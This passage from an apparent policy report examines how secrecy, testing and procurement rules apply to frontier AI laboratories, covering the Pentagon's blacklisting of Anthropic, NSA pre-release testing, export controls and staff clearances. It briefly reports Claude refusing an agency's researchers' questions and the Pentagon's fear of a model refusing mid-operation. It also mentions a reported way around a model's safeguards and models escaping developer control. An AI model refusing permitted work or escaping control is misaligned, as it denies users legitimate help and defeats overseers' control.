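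A critic could fairly reply that if the thesis predicts only that dangerous workplaces will have strict rules, it is no longer alarming, because oil refineries and airports have strict rules too. Its defenders need evidence that the rules spread beyond the workplace. They have some in the British disclosure law, the broader role of the nuclear police, French transport secrecy and the American claim to own ideas from the moment someone has them. None of these has come close to ending democracy in its country, and legislators or officials could repeal or narrow each one, as the French government did with its transport rule.

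Hayes can still reply that the disaster has not happened yet. No one is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from a civilian plant, so no democracy has had to decide whether to search every house in a city. Neither the American contractor record nor the French one is evidence against this reply. But Hayes also made the bolder claim that deploying more reactors "must" lead society toward authoritarianism. He was wrong about that, since France gets well over half its electricity from reactors and is still a democracy.

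The more modest claim, that these technologies create authoritarian enclaves and put steady pressure on the society around them, holds up fairly well in the comparison. The strength of that pressure is uncertain, because democracies also passed harsh security laws after terrorist attacks that had nothing to do with nuclear power. Parliament, for example, created Britain's disclosure offence in an act it passed three months after the attacks of September 2001.

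## How AI companies handle classified work and government testing now

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can work for the Pentagon without becoming secret organizations. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A company can therefore use one copy for its public service and put another on a classified government network. An intelligence officer can enter a secret report into the second copy without anyone at the company's headquarters seeing the report or the model's answer.

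This arrangement fits the need-to-know principle because very few of the company's staff have to handle secrets. It also means the company cannot see what officials do with its model. The company can influence that use only through its contract terms and how it trains the model, and in 2026 the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's use of both.

### Commercial models on classified networks

People with clearances still have to install and maintain the model, and they may be the company's own employees. When OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it promised that cleared OpenAI engineers would work with the government. A company can also rely on a cloud provider that already runs classified computers, or on another contractor that builds the model into its own product. Anthropic's Claude ran on classified networks inside Maven, a set of tools from the contractor Palantir, according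 to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. It added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements allow the companies' models to run on networks for Secret data and on the most highly classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not disclose prices or starting dates. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", a remark evidently aimed at Anthropic, which was not included.

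The Pentagon did not say in its announcement which of the eight companies hold facility clearances. Several must, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022 that covers work up to Top Secret, and SpaceX launches spy satellites. It is less clear whether the model developers hold clearances, because a developer can give its model's weights to a cleared cloud company without receiving classified information itself. OpenAI's promise of cleared engineers suggests that it has a clearance, since contractors' employees normally get theirs through a cleared employer.

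In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train special versions of their models on classified data. A model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them to a user who has no need to know them, so officials would probably have to treat the new weights as secret. The company would then have a classified product as well as a commercial one, much as an aircraft maker may sell both bombers and airliners.

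### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March 2026.

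The government normally reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Unlike the loss of a clearance, the label keeps a company's products out of the Pentagon's systems and out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. A shipbuilder that had used Claude to write software for a Navy contract might therefore have to replace Claude, even though the shipbuilder had no part in the dispute.

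Hegseth made the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated both the statute behind it and the First Amendment. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

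The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation under its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that this statute does not require one, a reading the dissenting judge rejected.

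The Pentagon has a real interest in reliability, since a commander can't renegotiate a contract during a battle, but the evidence was weak relative to the penalty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which almost any software supplier can do.

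Officials' own conduct also makes the danger look smaller. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. By May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The military's continued reliance on Claude is hard to reconcile with an urgent need to remove it, though the military may have had no replacement ready.

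Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that no company could keep a safety promise if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring a designation.

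On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

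Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which covers much more than the two uses in the original dispute. Exclusion had not ruined the company, which had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion.

### Testing before release

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, the Commerce Department was testing the company's models. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and these continue under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026 the center also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

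The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can find out whether a model could help with an attack when it would otherwise refuse. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, where experts can compare a model's answers with secret information.

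President Trump brought the intelligence agencies further into testing with an executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains in full. Suppose a laboratory plans to give a new model to a few chosen partners on 1 November. The order envisages the following steps:

1. The laboratory asks the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
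2. If the model is covered, the laboratory can give officials access for up to 30 days before the partners receive it, so from 2 October.
3. The laboratory and officials together choose the "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Each step is voluntary, and Trump specified in the order that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

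### Voluntary requests and existing powers

The order left agencies' existing powers intact, however, and officials soon used one of them. On 12 June Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had used a Commerce Department licensing regime to block foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation.

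Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would start in limited preview "at the request of the US government". In July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a full launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

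CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval, through a new program called Gold Eagle, for their lists of early partners. Each company had previously chosen its own partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes the White House's reply that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is "voluntary".

The case for calling this compulsion is strongest for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI itself said why it had held the model back. The claim about Gold Eagle depends on two unnamed people. But a company may reasonably fear refusing a request from an official who has other ways to stop its sales. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on different grounds, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race by encouraging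 innovation.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to write the voluntary framework. They finished on time, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

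Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and use is restricted even for the developer's own employees.

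The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several of the models that most worry Washington are Chinese open-weight models. Small American developers of open models complain that customers may prefer a rival's model that the government seems to have approved. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

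The government has some good reasons for confidentiality. Trump's order is meant to protect American intellectual property from theft, and it requires confidentiality and protection against insiders when officials receive a model. No company would hand over an unreleased model without such promises. The order does not explain why the benchmark is secret, but a serious hacking test may draw on the NSA's own methods or on unpatched flaws. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do well or badly on them.

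None of this justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A power company could learn what it must do to qualify without seeing the test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes publishing such criteria. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It recommends bringing in government-funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money, to check the benchmark while keeping it secret.

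Critics who rarely agree about regulation all object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for AI, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies can read. Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually argues for lighter regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn which companies had joined or how officials had reached their conclusions.

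Representative Lori Trahan says that the governance of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move oversight into a civilian-led federal framework.

The Commerce Department's center, which used to publish its evaluations, shows why civilian control may not be enough. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told the center to pause public reports while the administration carried out the new order. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

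In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and was still not publishing. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the center needed money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Others feared that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Meanwhile, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force on AI, so responsibility seems to be moving away from the kind of agency Trahan has in mind.

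### Secret tests and secret rules

The contractor program keeps information secret under public rules. The drone-boat start-up described earlier can look up DCSA's requirements before it applies, and its contract specifies which information is classified. A laboratory that missed the August briefing cannot read the framework, so it can't judge whether its next model is covered or whether officials treat it the same way as its competitors. Bounded secrecy could include a classified hacking test, but it is much harder to reconcile with hidden rules about who must take the test and who receives the model afterwards.

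A contractor's duties come from a signed agreement, in which it accepts inspection in return for access to classified work. A laboratory that submits a model for testing may have no government contract. The order lets the laboratory refuse, but officials might then use export controls or find its products too risky to buy. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. It also provides no appeal for a laboratory that disagrees with the NSA, or for a partner that officials leave off the list.

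In its favour, the testing arrangement places a much lighter burden on people. Laboratories do not have to background-check all their staff or stop publishing research, and the review of a model lasts a month at most. The exception is the reported limits on employees' use of their own model. Although a defense contractor must keep government secrets from uncleared staff, it can normally let employees use the commercial products they made.

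Anthropic's lawsuits suggest that formal powers, though harsher, are easier to challenge than informal requests. Hegseth had to cite statutes and give reasons, and judges examined both, though they reached opposite results. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, it had no such formal decision to contest.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launch. If the government missed its deadline, the company could launch the model.

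The bill would take away a choice that laboratories have on paper, and it would give the NSA more power over commercial products than the June order does. It would also make the arrangement more like the contractor program in one important respect, because the Commerce Department would have to write regulations. The government normally publishes regulations in draft for comment, and companies can challenge them in court.

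## Which parts of an AI laboratory could be made secret, and by what law

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. This covers the government information that a defense contractor guards. But a frontier AI laboratory owns its weights and training methods and paid for them with private money, so officials can't simply declare its commercial model Secret.

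Many laboratories already keep their weights secret, because a rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying to train the model. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also makes stealing a trade secret for a foreign government punishable by up to 15 years in prison. But the owner of a trade secret is free to guard it badly or give it away, and several AI companies publish their weights for anyone to download. A secrecy law for AI would require owners to guard the secret well and forbid them to give it away.

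### Three designs

A hypothetical laboratory has 3,000 employees. About 200 of them can access the weights of its best model or know its full training method, and 50 work on a project for an intelligence agency.

The least restrictive design makes only the government work secret. Only the 50 people on the project, who hold clearances, can see the agency's questions, the model's answers and any version trained on classified data. Other employees can publish research and talk about their jobs, and the public still sees the products, papers and safety reports. Laboratories that do classified work operate roughly like this now. The weakness is that the model on the secret network started as a copy of the commercial one, so a spy who can't get into the agency could steal the commercial copy and have nearly the same abilities.

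A second design adds a protected core to an otherwise open company. The core consists of the weights of the strongest models and the few training methods that competitors don't know. Secrecy rules bind the 200 people with access and whoever runs the computers that hold the weights. Customers can still use the models and academics can still test them, but the public learns less about how the company made them.

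Weights and training methods, the two parts of that core, pose very different secrecy problems. Weights are a file of numbers, and two laboratories that train models separately will not produce the same numbers, so anyone who has the file got it from the laboratory that made it. An engineer can explain a training method in conversation, and an outside researcher may discover it independently. Secrecy over weights can therefore be limited to a defined group of people, whereas secrecy over methods would sooner or later have to stop outside researchers from sharing their own ideas.

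The strictest design requires clearances for all 3,000 employees, including the sales staff, and keeps research plans and test results secret unless officials release them. The weapons laboratories are the closest precedent, though they also publish a good deal of unclassified science. This design suits a consumer business badly, because officials would have to decide that the model's answers are public while nearly everything behind them is classified. Outsiders would also have to trust the company or the government about whether the model was safe.

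### What a laboratory can agree to

A contract is enough for the lightest design, and with a willing laboratory it could also create a protected core. The government might pay for a guarded data center and require in return that the weights never leave it. Courts readily enforce promises of secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his earnings from a book because he had broken a promise to let the agency review it first, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information.

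In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI models, according to Just Security. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA offer voluntary threat detection to developers and data centers that hold frontier weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a much larger national program to protect AI hardware, software, staff and buildings from theft and sabotage. All of these measures could be carried out without a new secrecy law.

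A laboratory can refuse a contract. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of these companies is a national security responsibility and should not be left as a private business decision. If they are right, the government needs some power over a laboratory that refuses.

### Export controls

The June 2026 order that restricted Anthropic's best models was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not reliably sort them by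 nationality. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, though the company called the problem narrow.

The legal mechanism, export control, is older than AI. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export rules cover technology as well as goods. If a company in California reveals controlled technology to a French employee, the rules treat that as an export to France. The Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license immediately and without public comment.

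How much of a laboratory these rules cover depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit most clearly, since they are the technology itself. A model's answers might also count if they contained the information needed to develop a controlled item such as a cyberweapon.

Ordinary use of the model is much harder to fit under export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user never sees the weights or the source code, and that the department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. Officials could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer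 runs, even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

A narrower problem with Lutnick's letter was that it applied to all foreigners, while the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a list of countries that includes Russia and China. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that a model is information protected from such controls. A week later the department lifted the restrictions but made no promise about future models.

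Export controls would make a poor secrecy law even if they were on firm legal ground. They restrict what foreigners may receive, so every American citizen and permanent resident in our laboratory could still see the weights. They also generally exempt published material. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) points out that people can use open-source software without a transaction, so rules that depend on a transaction don't cover software shared this way. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Restoring it would be the quickest way to give weights some legal protection, though mainly against foreigners.

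### The Defense Production Act

In February 2026, when Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use another law, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the President could direct industry. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the act's powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The government can put its own order ahead of a company's other orders, which it does routinely. It can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate goods and services on conditions the President chooses, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. The act also lets officials collect information, and Biden used that power in 2023 to require AI developers to report on training, safety tests and model weights.

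None of these powers directly makes a company's property secret. Officials can learn how a laboratory protects its weights, but the act limits what they may then publish, so here the duty of secrecy falls on the government. To make a laboratory move its weights into a guarded building, officials would probably have to present the demand as a condition of allocating the laboratory's services. This would stretch language that the government once used to ration copper and aluminum. Rozenshtein adds that courts distrust agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, and that by default a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

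Hegseth could still have got his way by making the threat believable, whatever a court later decided. When Rozenshtein wrote, the act granting this power was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again.

### The Invention Secrecy Act and what secrecy costs

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private inventors without their consent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Outside wartime, an order lasts for up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. Violating the order can lead to two years in prison and the loss of the patent. About 6,000 orders were in force in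 the early 2020s, some of them on inventors who had received no public money.

Suppose our laboratory finds a way to train its models with half the computing power. The Pentagon could ask for a secrecy order if the laboratory applies for a patent, but the patent office has nothing to review if the laboratory uses the method without telling anyone. Weights would seldom come up, because a list of numbers is very hard to patent. The act therefore affects companies that were about to publish their methods, but not those that keep their methods to themselves and guard them badly.

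The act and its wartime predecessor are still useful evidence because economists have studied how secrecy orders affect private inventors. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross examined the roughly 11,200 patent applications ordered secret during the Second World War, which were concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so he could follow the affected firms and inventions afterwards. Firms moved their patenting away from the fields in which they had received orders, and they were still avoiding those fields in 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work based on them, but it seems to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended.

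Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied secrecy orders under the 1951 act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* They matched inventions that had been secret with similar ones that had not, then used patent citations and similarities in the text to measure how much later work built on each. Far less work built on the secret inventions. The gap remained after officials lifted the orders, so some of the missing work was apparently lost for good rather than delayed. Officials may, however, have chosen inventions that differed from the others in ways a patent doesn't show, and matching can't correct for that.

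Both studies concern inventions whose owners wanted to publish them. A laboratory that sells access to its model would not publish its weights anyway, so an order to keep them secret would do other researchers little harm. But AI researchers have long built on each other's papers, so keeping methods secret would do the kind of damage these studies found. The benefit might also be brief. IAPS estimates that China's AI developers are only seven or eight months behind the American frontier, so a secret method could lose most of its military value before the order's first annual renewal.

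### The hydrogen bomb article and a law for AI

Congress could go further and pass an AI law modeled on the Restricted Data rules, which would make weights or methods secret from the moment someone creates them. Only such a law could clearly force an unwilling laboratory to accept a protected core or become a fully cleared company. It would also reopen the constitutional question raised in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

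The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance. He worked out how the bomb functions by reading public documents, interviewing scientists and touring government plants. The government argued that his sources didn't matter. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought Morland's article was different, because the Pentagon Papers dealt with past events and because this time Congress had passed a law that let judges forbid disclosure. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He doubted that anyone could build a bomb in a basement from the article, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

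While the ban was in force, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it was available because officials had declassified it by mistake. The government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule, so Warren's reasoning does not bind future judges.

A law that made training methods secret would have the same problem on a much larger scale. In 1979 only a few outsiders were trying to work out the design of a hydrogen bomb, while thousands of people in universities and companies around the world are now trying to train better models. Officials would have to forbid many of them to publish their own ideas, and could not stop those abroad. Secrecy would no longer be bounded, because it would apply to people who had never worked for a laboratory or asked the government for anything.

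A law that covered only the weights would be easier to defend. It would still restrict a company that wanted to release its own model, and the company could argue that publishing is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can read them as programmers read code, but researchers do study and modify published weights and would say that they learn from them. A laboratory forced to withdraw a product might also demand compensation, which could be enormous for the most valuable models, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984.

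Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would control models differently. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Developers would also have to publish safety plans and reports on new models, which a fully cleared company could hardly do.

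Going to a judge first would have prevented an order like Lutnick's from taking effect overnight. This is not a complete safeguard, since Judge Warren granted the ban. The bill also comes from a company that would benefit from a high threshold. It is hard to predict whether Congress will pass any such law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but finds the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican president in office.

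### How much secrecy to want, and how much to expect

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) makes the clearest case for imposing secrecy. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, so he is not a natural supporter of more of it. He thinks the leading laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies, and that no business can defend itself alone against a foreign intelligence service. Requiring laboratories to publish their safety tests, as Anthropic's chief executive had proposed, would not prevent espionage.

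Arnold would leave low-risk models almost alone. For models of intermediate risk, the state would enforce secrecy only for especially sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centers, a new classification system for the models and the methods of building them, and clearances for staff. A task force of officials, laboratory executives and independent scientists would decide which models belong in each risk level, using criteria such as a model's autonomy and its capacity for strategic planning.

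The research organization RAND, which examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, also wants better protection for frontier AI. But it warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and make the country less competitive. Gross's findings support this warning, since firms did abandon fields in which the government had silenced them. Arnold's tiers would also be hard to apply, because a laboratory often can't tell how capable a model will be until it has trained it. By then, uncleared employees have built the model with methods that some of them have discussed with friends at other companies. His argument is much more persuasive for weights than for methods, because a single theft of the weights gives the thief the finished product.

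*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, concludes that every frontier laboratory is "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It is based on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. Drawing on national security professionals, the report describes how the United States could lose its lead. When an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, China could copy what it needs, quietly sabotage the laboratory's further work, and give the stolen technology to its own companies to finish, so that China benefits from the research before the US government does.

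Readers cannot check much of this, because many of the sources are anonymous and the published version has passages blacked out. Harris and Harris also found many of their sources through a network of insiders, who may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, they cite some public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and foreign spies are unlikely to be ignoring such valuable targets.

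A better objection is that government custody would not solve the problem Harris and Harris describe. Soviet agents got the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos while the Army was reading the mail. Harris and Harris concede that a national project built with today's hardware would risk putting Chinese components inside its most secret data centers. They also admit that superintelligence would concentrate power in a way existing checks and balances were not designed for, and they want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet shown how to build such a chain for a technology that a company also sells to the public. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that the closer laboratories move to the American state, the more reason China has to treat them as part of a military project and to pull its own laboratories closer in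 response.

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control of AI development gradually as its security worries grew, through measures such as reporting duties, limits on customers, staff vetting and control of research. They called this "soft nationalization". They did not expect the government to take over in one step, as it did with the atomic bomb, partly because American officials tend to trust private competition and partly because the companies involved were worth trillions of dollars and had built AI into the rest of their business.

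Events since then fit the prediction quite well. In 2026 the government used procurement bans, export controls and a testing program to gain influence over laboratories without buying a share in any of them. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is already under way and predicts that the laboratories will end up much like defense contractors, with private owners, security clearances and mandatory reports.

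The strongest objection to the forecast is that it assumes the government is only moderately worried. If officials believed a company was about to build something that could decide a war, they would probably find a way around high share prices and inconvenient statutes, as governments have done in other emergencies. The forecast is also so vague that almost any new rule seems to confirm it.

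## What the rules would mean for a laboratory's staff, investors and computers

Citizenship would be the first problem for a frontier AI laboratory that had to follow the contractor rules. Under the NISP Operating Manual, only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, so a researcher who has lived in California for ten years on a green card is ineligible. In the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, this rule would apply to all 3,000 employees under the whole-company design, but with a protected core it would apply only to the 200 people who can reach the weights or know the full training method.

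The manual allows an exception called a limited access authorization. A contractor can request one for a non-citizen with rare skills that a particular government contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, excludes intelligence and Restricted Data, and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country, so a British specialist might get one but a Chinese specialist almost certainly would not. If officials treated the weights as Top Secret, the exception would not help non-citizens who train the model.

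Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The rule would exclude a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. Laboratories do not publish the citizenship of their staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many people it would exclude.

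Researchers who could not work in the United States would have good alternatives. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 percent in 2022 to 34.2 percent in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. The figures come from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, and they changed partly because more Chinese researchers now stay at home. Laboratories already worry about recruitment without a citizenship rule. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reports that Anthropic listed American immigration policy among its business risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

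Anthropic faced something like such a rule in June 2026. The Commerce Department restricted its two best models for more than two weeks, and the company had to lock out its foreign employees as well as its customers. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

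### The recorder in the conference room

A criminal case from October 2026 helps test what a citizenship rule would achieve. On 30 September, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, and he pleaded not guilty.

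According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

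A judge denied Alfozan bail on 19 October, partly because his family had held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was continuing.

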